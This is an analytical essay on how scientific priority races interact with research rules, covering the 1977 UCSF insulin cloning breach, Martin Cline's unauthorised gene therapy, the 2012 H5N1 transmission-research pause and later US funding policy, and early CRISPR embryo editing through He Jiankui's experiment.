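Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent, and neither side in the later lawsuit disputed that it began as a mistake. That description seems fair for the first 19 days. The news had reached Ullrich third-hand, and the difference between "approved" and "certified" was easy to miss. NIH's recombinant DNA office, which admitted to being desperately understaffed, often passed on even its formal decisions by telephone. Seeburg made the same mistake, which also suggests that the misunderstanding was common.

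The race may have contributed to this ignorance of the rules. Yi quotes a writer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in that period, found the young scientists intensely competitive, and thought "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". A phone call to Gartland's office would have cleared up the confusion, but the caller risked being told that the work had to stop.

The breach was no longer "inadvertent" after 4 February. The researchers went on studying the clones for at least 27 more days, and destroyed them either two days after that or more than two weeks later. Yet when the story broke, The Harvard Crimson reported their claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. UCSF's biosafety committee wrote that it had "no satisfactory explanation" for the work after 4 February. On the most charitable reading, the meeting left the researchers unsure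 of the plasmid's status, but that was a reason to stop and ask. Junior researchers were mainly responsible for the February work, while the two professors decided in March to keep the DNA and avoid a formal report.

Competition from Harvard was the obvious reason for the team to carry on. Gilbert's group there was known for its better source material, rat tumours that produced large amounts of insulin. Cook-Deegan describes researchers working around the clock as they neared a result, under a committee that met four times a year. But Harvard was already a rival in 1976, when the team obeyed the rules and, Rutter testified, delayed its experiments until a better plasmid became available. By February 1977 the team had far more to lose, because stopping meant shelving clones that might already contain the gene for an unknown period. If it had stopped on 4 February and waited for pMB9, it would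 have lost more than ten weeks.

Money is a weaker explanation for the February breach, since the first recorded talks with companies date from March, after Ullrich had found the gene. Money probably mattered more in what the professors did next. The correct belief that pBR322 was harmless must also have made it easier to carry on, but a team with no rival could have thought the rule pointless and still waited ten weeks. So the race probably helped cause the breach, though the evidence is circumstantial.

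The Harvard group may not have been close to cloning the insulin gene. Stern reports that the student doing the cloning there was practising on a different gene because his colleagues could not yet supply him with the one for insulin. The UCSF team could not have known this. Structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey thought they were several times more likely to be scooped than they were, and the insulin researchers may have made a similar mistake.

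### The Senate hearing and the patent case

Investigations at UCSF and NIH ended without further action. In November 1977 Rutter testified before a Senate subcommittee considering whether to regulate all recombinant DNA research. He said that the patent application was not based on work with pBR322 and that commercial interests had not motivated the use of the plasmid.

The matter resurfaced after the University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly in 1990 for infringing its insulin patents. Lilly replied that the university had obtained the patent on the rat work dishonestly. In December 1995 a federal judge in Indiana agreed. He found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, and he did not believe Rutter and Goodman's testimony that they had changed their minds and destroyed the DNA after writing the registered letters.

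He also found that the results in *Science* came from the forbidden plasmid. The main evidence was four fragments of the insulin gene described in the paper. Copying RNA into DNA gives pieces that start and stop at different points, so a second experiment should not yield the same set. Three of the fragments began and ended exactly where three clones in Ullrich's notes on pBR322 did, and the fourth matched other data from the same work. Gilbert pointed this out as an expert witness for Lilly, though he conceded that one of the matches could be chance. He was hardly neutral, having lost the race to UCSF, but Ullrich and an expert for the university agreed that the fourth fragment was very unlikely to turn up twice.

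Goodman's notes also undermined what Rutter had told the Senate. On 9 March 1977, a week after the team confirmed that it had the gene, Goodman told Lilly. On 12 March he met Genentech, which offered him research money, shares and a consultancy. Three days later he warned Genentech that the gene was in "Boyer plasmid", and wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results and that Rutter had not been candid with the senators. He declared the patent unenforceable, in part because nobody could tell whether the university would have applied first if its scientists had followed the rules that bound their competitors.

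Cook-Deegan wrote his paper while the university's appeal was pending. That July, the Federal Circuit's decision in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997) overturned this part of the judgment. The judges accepted that the team appeared to have used pBR322. But they held that naming the wrong plasmid mattered only if it could have changed the patent examiner's decision, and the method worked equally well with either plasmid. They called it "unfounded speculation" that obeying the guidelines might have kept the university from being the first to apply. The university still lost, because its patent claimed the insulin genes of humans and other vertebrates but gave the sequence only for the rat.

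The appeal judges applied a high standard of proof to a question of patent law, so their decision does not settle whether the forbidden work with pBR322 won the team the race. If the team really did repeat everything with pMB9, the earlier work gave it little more than practice. But if the published fragments came from pBR322, as the trial judge found, the team had them weeks before it could legally have started.

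The breach brought the UCSF scientists bad publicity and, long afterwards, an embarrassing trial, but the scientist who lost funding at the end of 1977 was Charles Thomas of Harvard. Thomas had publicly called the dangers of gene splicing imaginary, and environmentalists discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated, then concluded that his laboratory had never broken the guidelines. In that first year, researchers risked more by antagonizing people and having incomplete paperwork than by breaking the rules and keeping quiet.

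### Martin Cline's gene therapy experiments

NIH was much harder on Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In May 1979 he and his colleagues asked the university's ethics committee for permission to treat inherited blood disorders by putting a working gene into patients' cells. The committee wanted advice from outside experts. Cline resisted because he did not want competitors to learn his ideas, and the university let him exclude direct rivals from the panel. All four experts still judged the experiment premature.

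Cline went abroad without waiting for the UCLA committee's decision. In July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, a disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He mixed some of their cells with DNA, irradiated part of their bone marrow to make room for the treated cells, and then put those cells back. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished.

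Cook-Deegan's account leaves little doubt that Cline acted deliberately. He had promised to cut up the DNA before using it, which would have taken the experiment outside the recombinant DNA guidelines. Instead he used recombinant DNA, while assuring the patients and the hospital in Israel that he would not. When an NIH ethicist asked him about rumours of the experiments, he denied them. He had never tested the exact procedure in animals. Neither patient is known to have been harmed by it, and both later did well on a conventional treatment.

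The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October 1980. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigation report to any new application for NIH money. Cook-Deegan considers the punishment fair and thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the worst part. That damage would have defeated Cline's purpose if he had acted to make his name.

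It is harder to say whether Cline was in a race. He guarded his ideas from competitors, and the first successful gene therapy would have made him famous. But no other team seems to have been about to try the same thing, and the first authorised gene therapy did not take place until 1990. Cline maintained that he was thinking of his patients, and a doctor who overrated his own treatment could have acted alone for that reason, as in the unilateralist's curse. His lies to the patients count against this explanation. Ambition is a likely motive, but he could have wanted to be first even without a rival.

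### How well the rules held

Cook-Deegan concludes that scientists mostly respected the recombinant DNA rules, at first because they worried about the hazards, and later because they understood that a scandal could turn the public against their work and bring stricter controls. NIH also helped by relaxing the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. He suspects that heavier or less flexible rules would have led to more breaches.

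The true number of breaches over these several years may well be higher than two, though nothing suggests that they were common. Rumours and newspaper reporters brought both known cases to light, and NIH opened its investigations afterwards. A laboratory whose members all kept quiet might never have attracted attention. Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science, told The Harvard Crimson in October 1977 that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended totally on scientists regulating themselves.

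The rules also slowed some competitors much more than others. Once the race moved from rat insulin to human insulin, in 1978, both university teams had to leave the country. Gilbert's group had one month at Porton Down, a British military laboratory, and Ullrich went to a Lilly laboratory in France, where the requirements were slightly looser. Both trips failed, at least partly because the researchers' materials had become contaminated in transit or during preparation. Genentech's scientists used a synthetic gene and worked at the City of Hope and in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. On 24 August 1978 they became the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

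Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines together set the field back by two or three years at most. That may be a modest delay for the field as a whole, but a delay that affects only some teams can decide who comes first. Stern doubts that it decided this race by itself. He thinks Genentech won largely because it had a single goal, whereas the professors also had students to train and scientific questions to answer. Even without the contamination, he thinks, Ullrich would not have beaten Genentech, and Gilbert might at best have tied. Yi gives regulation more weight, arguing that it shaped Genentech's strategy from early on. Either way, the exemption for synthetic DNA does not excuse what happened at UCSF in 1977, because Harvard was then working with natural rat genes under the same guidelines.

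The secrecy also mattered because Congress was considering whether to regulate recombinant DNA research. By March 1977 its members had introduced two bills, with 14 more to follow, and most people expected some law to pass. On 7 March, three days after Rutter learned of the breach, protesters disrupted a debate on the research at the National Academy of Sciences. Fredrickson was trying to keep the rules flexible and leave much of the reviewing to the universities. His deputy knew about the breach by 19 March, but Congress and the public did not learn of it until the end of September.

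Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have led to a stricter law. It might also have reassured people if the scientists had promptly reported and corrected an honest mistake. No law ever passed, and he thinks a rigid one would have been a serious error because the feared hazards never appeared. He attributes Congress's loss of interest partly to early successes in gene cloning, including the insulin gene, which drew attention to the benefits. Legislators heard about the insulin success in May but didn't learn until four months later that the scientists had broken the rules during the work.

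## The bird flu transmissibility studies and the pause of 2012

Influenza researchers paused in January 2012, after two teams had already done the experiments that caused the alarm and sent the results to journals, whereas the moratorium of 1974 had stopped gene-splicing researchers before they did most of the experiments they feared. Ron Fouchier led one of the influenza teams, at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Each team had made a virus related to H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

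### What the two teams wanted to learn

H5N1 had been killing poultry since the 1990s, and people occasionally caught it from birds. *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012) reported 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virus had never achieved sustained spread from person to person, and flu researchers disagreed about whether it could.

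Some thought that H5N1 would never adapt to people because it had not done so after so many years, or that it would become milder if it did. Fouchier found the first argument weak. According to Medical Xpress (2011), he tested it over about a decade, with NIH funding, approval from the relevant oversight bodies and a laboratory that Erasmus built for the purpose.

In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka made the public health case for the research in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*. They argued that if the virus can adapt to mammals, governments have more reason to prepare for a pandemic. People who monitor the virus in birds would also know which changes to look for, and vaccine makers could choose better candidates. The three scientists conceded that the benefits might not be immediate.

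*Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reports that four sceptical public health scientists called predictions of how flu will behave from its genes "highly speculative" and pointed out that years can pass before anyone sequences a sample's genes. Their objection weakens the promise of early warning more than the case for taking H5N1 seriously.

The results also alarmed people who worried about biological weapons and laboratory accidents. A virus as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as seasonal flu could kill millions, and a paper explaining how to make one might help somebody do so deliberately. In October 2011 the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December the board advised leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. It also questioned the safety precautions,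 since both teams had worked one step below the highest level of containment.

### From the Malta conference to the end of the pause

Fouchier had announced his result in September 2011 at a flu conference in Malta. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*. On 20 December the US government asked both journals to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The request had no legal force. The journals were willing to comply if responsible scientists could still get the details. Fouchier and Kawaoka criticised the request but complied.

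On 20 January 2012 the two men and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, in a letter that both journals printed. They promised not to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and not to experiment with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) notes that the letter did not mention postponing the two papers. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues worried that a government might otherwise stop the research.

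In February the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a group of mostly flu researchers. They opposed withholding the details and recommended that the pause continue until regulators had settled the safety conditions for further work. The biosecurity board then considered revised versions of the papers. In March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, but 6 of its 18 voting members opposed publishing certain details of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June.

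The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, saying that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called this premature and irresponsible. He told CIDRAP that nobody independent had yet weighed the risks against the benefits (*Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013). An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an assessment was missing, but credited the pause with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the precautions.

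### How Fouchier described his virus

Fouchier's public account of his work changed during the controversy. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, compares Fouchier's statements date by date in *Science versus Spin* (2012). He argues that Fouchier made the virus sound terrifying when he wanted interest in the study, and much less so once the alarm threatened its publication.

The conference newspaper in Malta quoted Fouchier as saying the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. *New Scientist* reported that it had killed ferrets that caught it through the air. In November he told *Science* it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". But at a public meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012, he said that it spread less well than seasonal flu, and that no ferret that caught it through the air had died or become severely ill.

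In an interview that March, Fouchier replied that many press quotations were wrong. He said that his original paper and his Malta talk had both described ferrets that fell ill, but did not die, after catching the virus through the air. But Michael Imperiale, a member of the biosecurity board who had read the original paper, said it had led the board to believe such infections were lethal. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because there is no recording of the talk and the original paper is not public.

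Fouchier's reply is less convincing on how easily the virus spread. Two publications quoted his remarks from Malta in almost the same words, and in November his institution said in a press release that the virus could spread easily and rapidly through the air. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that Fouchier did not respond when *Science* asked to discuss the discrepancy.

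Sandman acknowledges that he is inferring Fouchier's motives. Fouchier may have stressed the danger at first because he wanted to persuade sceptics that nature could produce such a virus, which was the point of the study. All seven board members whom *Science* contacted said that, at first sight, the new account did not change their views. One of them, Arturo Casadevall, said the issue was that a laboratory-made virus could now spread between mammals, whatever its other properties.

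### How far this was a race

The two teams worked on the same question at the same time and reached very similar results. This was a priority race only if each wanted to be first, and the evidence for that is thin. The most direct statement comes from a colleague, the virologist Andrew Pekosz, in Martin Enserink's January 2012 profile for *Science*. Pekosz described the two team leaders as competitors and rivals "in a healthy way". They often spoke in the same sessions at meetings, so each must have known roughly what interested the other. Neither seems to have said publicly that he was racing, and the journals' public role concerned safety and openness rather than competition.

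Fouchier's reasons for the experiments did not depend on a rival. He had disagreed with the sceptics for years, and he would probably have tested their claim even if Kawaoka had been working on something else. His early announcement in Malta is ambiguous, because a scientist afraid of being scooped might keep quiet until the paper was out, but might also want a public date on the result. By January 2012 the two men were in touch every day, though by then they shared a problem with the US government.

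The order of publication is weak evidence of who was faster in the laboratory. Kawaoka's paper appeared seven weeks before Fouchier's, but the biosecurity board had more doubts about Fouchier's, and Dutch export rules were a further complication. *Designer Flu*, in Science News, reports that those rules kept Fouchier from giving details at a meeting in London that spring, when Kawaoka already had American permission to present his results in full.

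There was also no breach for the race to explain, because nobody had agreed not to do the experiments and both teams had approval. The race might have led each team to work faster or check less, but no evidence has emerged that either did. The bird flu case is therefore more useful as evidence of what researchers give up by stopping.

### Who bore the cost of the pause

When the pause began, the two leading teams had already finished the work that would bring them most of the credit. They could still publish it, and no rival could get the result first by breaking the pause. The two teams had little left to gain by breaking it themselves, so the pause lasting a year is weak evidence that restraint can survive a close race.

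The biosecurity board's request to leave out the method threatened Fouchier and Kawaoka's credit more directly, because the omission would have weakened their claim to the result. Both men objected to withholding details and helped start the pause, as scientists protecting their priority would. But many scientists with no stake in either paper also objected to what they saw as censorship, so the two may have been defending a principle.

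The pause could have done more harm to a team that was close behind. One such team may have been at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China, where researchers made hybrid flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs. But CIDRAP's *Study* reports that they said they had done all the experiments before the pause began. If so, they too lost little. A team that had to abandon a nearly finished experiment would have had no paper to publish from it, and might be as hard to find as the structural biologists who gave up before depositing a protein.

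Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded both studies, said in June 2012 that the pause affected only a handful of groups, most of them funded by the NIH. Many of the 39 signers may therefore have given up nothing. Those who did work on transmission lost a year of follow-up studies, such as tests of whether other strains of H5N1 could adapt in the same way. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost that year too, and they may have had more follow-up work planned than anyone else.

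The burden on laboratories became more uneven when the pause ended. Fouchier said he would within weeks restart the part of his work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for new American guidelines. The signers had decided not to hold everyone back until the United States was ready, because they did not know how long that would take. In their October article, Fouchier and colleagues had called it unreasonable to wait for every country. The decision was understandable after a year, but it let some laboratories start again while their competitors had to wait.

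Sandman (2013), in *The Moratorium on H5N1 Bioengineering Research*, doubts that the pause was ever meant as a safety measure. He calls it a communication strategy to reassure the public, and notes that it bound only the signers and people who received or wanted American public funds. The letter partly supports him, since its signers wrote of the need to explain the precautions and the benefits of the research. But during the pause the WHO issued safety guidance telling laboratories not to do such work if they could not control the risks.

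Ilaria Capua, an Italian flu researcher and one of the signers, had wanted a more basic discussion. She asked whether the experiments should continue at all, and what would happen if 200 laboratories had such viruses in 20 years. Fouchier answered the general worry about accidents by saying that researchers had worked on dangerous pathogens for over a century and very little had gone wrong.

### American funding rules from 2013 to 2026

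Two days after the pause ended, Collins and Fauci (2013) announced in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* that researchers with US funding would not resume work, in the United States or abroad, until the health department had finished a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund. That August, 22 flu researchers publicly proposed similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9. According to Yong, in *Bird Flu Experiments Proposed*, they wanted to avoid a repeat of the H5N1 controversy by discussing the work in advance.

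In October 2014 the US government went further and stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments that could make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more contagious or more harmful in mammals. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. A 2024 policy combined this review with older rules on research that could be misused.

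President Trump's executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and promised a stricter policy within months. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without one. NIH meanwhile suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the rules. Some scientists thought these projects were a poor target because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

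The United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on 20 July 2026. Earlier rules concentrated on listed or potentially pandemic pathogens, but the new policy covers any biological agent that can cause harm. It forbids federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that have one of seven kinds of result, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one.

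Scientists must state in writing whether they think their project might fall under the ban. If it might, they and a committee at their institution must assess its risks and benefits, and a new independent body then advises the funding agency. That body may also check up to a quarter of the statements that a project falls outside the ban. A scientist who breaks the rules, or fails to recognise and report a forbidden result, can lose all current federal funding and up to five years of further support for life sciences research.

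In terms of the two-lab example, this makes the penalty large but leaves the chance of detection uncertain. If only random checks could catch a false statement, the expected sanction would be at most a quarter of the penalty. Colleagues and published papers may raise the chance of detection, as rumours and reporters did in the gene-splicing cases.

A severe penalty also works badly if researchers cannot tell what it applies to. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to scare scientists away from all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function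 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to explain how they will apply it, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November, and keeps the suspended projects on hold until the guidance and the review body are in place. No NIH guidance seems to have appeared by early December. NIH also plans to replace the gene-splicing guidelines that date from the 1970s. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a single biosafety policy for all biological hazards, with fewer demands on low-risk work.

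### What funding conditions could do

The best comparison between a voluntary pause and a funding condition comes from Fouchier's laboratory in January 2013. Fouchier thought the research was safe and important, and he had Dutch approval. He planned to restart the experiments that NIH did not fund, while those it did fund had to wait. He held the same views about both, so the difference must have come largely from the funding. This is only one laboratory, but it suggests that a funder can maintain restraint after scientists have decided they no longer need it.

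Funders also do not compete for credit as laboratories do. When the leading teams propose a pause, their rivals may suspect them of protecting their lead. A funder can stop leaders and followers together, including researchers who never signed on to a pause. That should weaken the incentive to race among everyone it funds.

It is hard to say how much the voluntary pause achieved without NIH's help. NIH, which funded most of the groups concerned, promised to observe the pause from the first day. A signer who carried on would have risked offending the field's main funder, and that risk may have kept signers to the pause even before January 2013.

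A funding condition doesn't bind researchers who have other money. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must report dangerous experiments that somebody else pays for, but those without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules. If one country makes its scientists wait, a team elsewhere can get ahead, much as Genentech gained from the exemption for synthetic DNA. The laboratories bound by the rules then lose ground in the race to be first, whether or not they are the most likely to have an accident.

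## The race to edit human embryos

In March 2015, two groups of scientists asked their colleagues to hold back from altering the genes of human embryos. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a pause in gene splicing, signed one of the appeals. By then, at least one team had edited embryos in the laboratory, and it published its results the following month. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. By 2025, several companies were raising money to develop embryo editing for use in pregnancies.

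### Editing in a dish and starting a pregnancy

All these scientists used CRISPR-Cas9, or CRISPR for short, a gene-editing tool that biologists adapted in 2012 from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. In CRISPR, a short piece of RNA guides a protein to a matching DNA sequence, which the protein cuts. The cell then repairs the cut. Usually it joins the loose ends and gains or loses a few letters of DNA, which often disables the gene. Sometimes it repairs the cut by copying a similar stretch of DNA instead. Scientists who want to correct a mutation therefore supply a template with the right sequence and hope the cell copies it.

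CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place. In an embryo, it may also edit only some cells, or edit cells differently, which produces a mosaic of cells with slightly different DNA. This mosaicism is hard to detect, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. An embryo may pass the test even though its other cells carry errors.

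Doctors already use CRISPR to treat patients, for example by editing the blood cells of people with sickle cell disease. Patients normally don't pass these changes on to their descendants, but a person who grew from an edited embryo could. Scientists therefore call embryo editing of this kind heritable or germline editing.

An experiment that edits an embryo in a dish lasts a few days and ends when the embryo is destroyed. Some people object to any such experiment, but an edit can affect a child only if a doctor transfers the embryo to a womb. Most of the argument since 2015 has been about whether scientists should avoid editing human embryos altogether or only avoid starting pregnancies with them.

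### What the appeals asked for

*Nature* published the stricter appeal on 12 March 2015. Its lead author, Edward Lanphier, ran Sangamo BioSciences, a company that edits the non-reproductive cells of patients, and chaired an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. He and four co-authors wrote that "scientists should agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Gene Editing in Human Embryos Ignites Controversy*. According to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, this ruled out editing human embryos even for research.

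A week later *Science* published an appeal by 18 people, among them Berg, the biologist David Baltimore, and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing. Cussins (2015) compares the two texts in *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* The *Science* group "strongly discouraged" any attempt to use germline editing in patients while scientists and governments discussed the implications, even in countries where the law might allow it. But the group encouraged laboratory research into how well CRISPR worked and how often it went wrong. On the same day the International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a moratorium on clinical use, and it also supported laboratory research (*Moral reasons to edit the human genome*).

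A team that edited embryos in a dish would therefore have gone against Lanphier's appeal and complied with the other two. Lanphier was also asking laboratories to give up more, because several were close to a publishable experiment on embryos, while hardly anyone was ready to start a pregnancy. MIT Technology Review's *Engineering the Perfect Baby*, published a week before Lanphier's comment, found scientists in the United States, China and Britain working towards germline editing. The *Science* group asked these laboratories to give up very little that they could have done that year.

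Lanphier and his co-authors said they feared a public outcry that would also harm the treatment of patients with non-heritable edits. Such treatment was Sangamo's business, so the pause they wanted would have protected their own work while stopping other people's. This does not make their safety argument wrong. In *Germ-line editing*, the philosophers Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu countered that argument by pointing out that many technologies, including IVF, had unpredictable effects on later generations when doctors first used them.

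### The first edited embryos

Junjiu Huang's group at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first paper on edited human embryos, *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2015), on 18 April 2015. The group used eggs that two sperm had fertilised, which occur in 2 to 5 per cent of IVF fertilisations. These eggs begin to divide but cannot develop normally, so clinics discard them. The group wanted to edit the gene for beta-globin, part of the haemoglobin molecule. Mutations in this gene cause beta-thalassaemia, a form of the blood disease that Martin Cline tried to treat in 1980.

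Huang's group first tried CRISPR on a standard human cell line, where 14 of the 29 copies of the gene they examined matched the template perfectly. The results in embryos were much worse. Scientific American's *Chinese Scientists Genetically Modify Human Embryos* gives the numbers at the start of the experiment, and the group's paper gives the rest.

| Stage | Embryos |
|---|---|
| Injected with CRISPR | 86 |
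| Survived for 48 hours | 71 |
| Tested successfully | 54 |
| Cut at the target gene | 28 |
| Repaired with the supplied template | 4 |
| Repaired by copying a related gene | 7 |

The template worked in 7 per cent of the embryos tested, and the edited embryos were mosaics. Almost twice as many had instead copied a similar gene nearby on the same chromosome. A doctor who tried to correct one mutation in this way could introduce others. The group also examined the protein-coding parts of the genome in six embryos and found unintended cuts in two. They expected to find more if they searched the whole genome.

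Liang and colleagues concluded that clinical use might be premature and that testing before implantation could not predict the outcome in a mosaic embryo. Huang told *Nature*'s reporters that his group had stopped because the method would have to work almost every time in normal embryos. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, says in Scientific American's *Human Embryo Editing Sparks Epic Ethical Debate* that the group could have avoided many of its problems with more up-to-date methods. Huang accepted the criticism that CRISPR might behave differently in embryos with an extra set of chromosomes.

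Huang probably had rivals. A Chinese source told *Nature* that at least four groups in China were editing human embryos. But there is no evidence that his group skipped a precaution or hurried because of competition. The experiment was legal in China, and the group had finished it before anyone published an appeal. The group could still have withheld its paper after Lanphier's comment appeared. Instead it published the paper and cited both appeals in support of more safety research.

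### What the journals did

Huang said that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds. Both journals declined to comment, so it is unclear how much ethical concerns influenced their decisions. Editors might also have rejected the paper because the method worked in only 4 of 54 embryos, although the first experiment of its kind would normally interest both journals.

The paper then went to *Protein & Cell*, a Beijing-based journal. The journal received it on 30 March and accepted it on 1 April, according to the dates printed on the paper. Critics doubted that anyone could have reviewed it properly in two days. The journal rejected the charge, and a fast decision is less surprising for a paper that other journals have already considered. Still, two days left little time for the ethical deliberation the editors said they had given the paper.

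Zhang (2015), in *Urgency to rein in the gene-editing technology*, defended her journal's decision to publish. She wrote that publication was not an endorsement but "the sounding of an alarm". She also asked researchers to voluntarily avoid any study that might pose safety or ethical risks until there was agreement on new rules. Her journal was thus giving scientific credit for a kind of work it wanted others to put off. But the embryo-editing paper contained the best evidence then available that editing embryos was unsafe. If every journal had refused it, the next team might have learned this only by repeating the experiment.

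Refusing to publish is an unusual sanction because it reduces the prize. In the two-lab example, a lab gains by breaking a norm when the expected sanction is below (w − ½)V. If the best journals refuse a paper whoever sends it, V shrinks for both labs. Suppose publication in a lesser journal is worth half as much, and the winner's share is the 0.71 that structural biologists expected in Hill and Stein's survey. The threshold then falls from 21 to about 10, so a milder penalty is enough to deter both labs.

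Refusal by journals only works as a deterrent if labs know about it beforehand. No leading journal seems to have announced in 2014 that it would reject papers on embryo editing, so Huang's group probably had no such policy to consider. Journals also have to act together, because one permissive editor can publish what all the others refuse, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of 20 journals independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a paper on ethical grounds, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent.

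### How much credit Huang lost

Many Chinese universities would have paid a cash bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, and it would probably have helped Huang's career more than one in *Protein & Cell*. But the controversy made him famous. In December 2015 *Nature* put him on its list of ten people who mattered that year. *The rising young scientist stars in China*, a friendly profile in *Protein & Cell*, cites this honour and calls the work a great breakthrough. *Nature*'s journalists work independently of the editors who select its research papers, so the journal did not contradict itself. Even so, young scientists in other laboratories would have seen that the first team got a good deal of the credit.

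Journals soon accepted such work more readily. Two more Chinese groups published embryo-editing papers in smaller specialist journals in 2016 and early 2017. In August 2017 *Nature* published a paper by Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon, who had used CRISPR on viable embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease. A British study of early development followed in *Nature* that September. *Protein & Cell* also continued to publish embryo-editing papers, including *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) and *Highly efficient base editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The subject was no longer unusual by 2023, when Liang, Mikhalchenko and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* on the limits of testing edited embryos.

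The rejections of 2015 therefore took away only part of the credit, because a lesser journal published the work. Scientists had largely settled the question by the time better papers arrived, so it would be unfair to conclude that editors abandoned a norm to publish them. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that laboratory research on embryos was needed and should proceed under proper oversight, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The stricter rule that Lanphier wanted never had broad support.

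In March 2015 Xingxu Huang of ShanghaiTech University, who is not part of Junjiu Huang's group, told *Nature*'s reporters that he was still seeking his ethics committee's permission to edit discarded embryos. While he waited, another team became the first to publish. He co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues, which came out more than two years after that first paper. Waiting for permission may have contributed to the delay, though it may have had other causes.

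### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui trained as a physicist, and had studied at Rice University and worked at Stanford before he joined the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells. Some people are born with a mutation in CCR5 that protects them from most strains of HIV, and he hoped to give embryos similar protection.

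The babies had little to gain from the edits. Clinics can prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing the sperm, and people can avoid infection later in life by ordinary means. According to excerpts from He Jiankui's unpublished manuscript that MIT Technology Review printed in December 2019, the edits did not reproduce the mutation that protects against HIV, and there were signs of mosaicism. He had created new versions of the gene whose effects nobody had studied, and started a pregnancy with embryos that carried them. A second pregnancy led to the birth of a third child in 2019.

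There is good evidence that He Jiankui wanted to be first. Before the announcement, he told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example". MIT Technology Review, which broke the story on 25 November 2018, quoted a statement in which his team hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive worldwide pursuit of gene editing. The team also compared the project with the invention of IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. Chinese investigators concluded that he had been seeking fame and profit.

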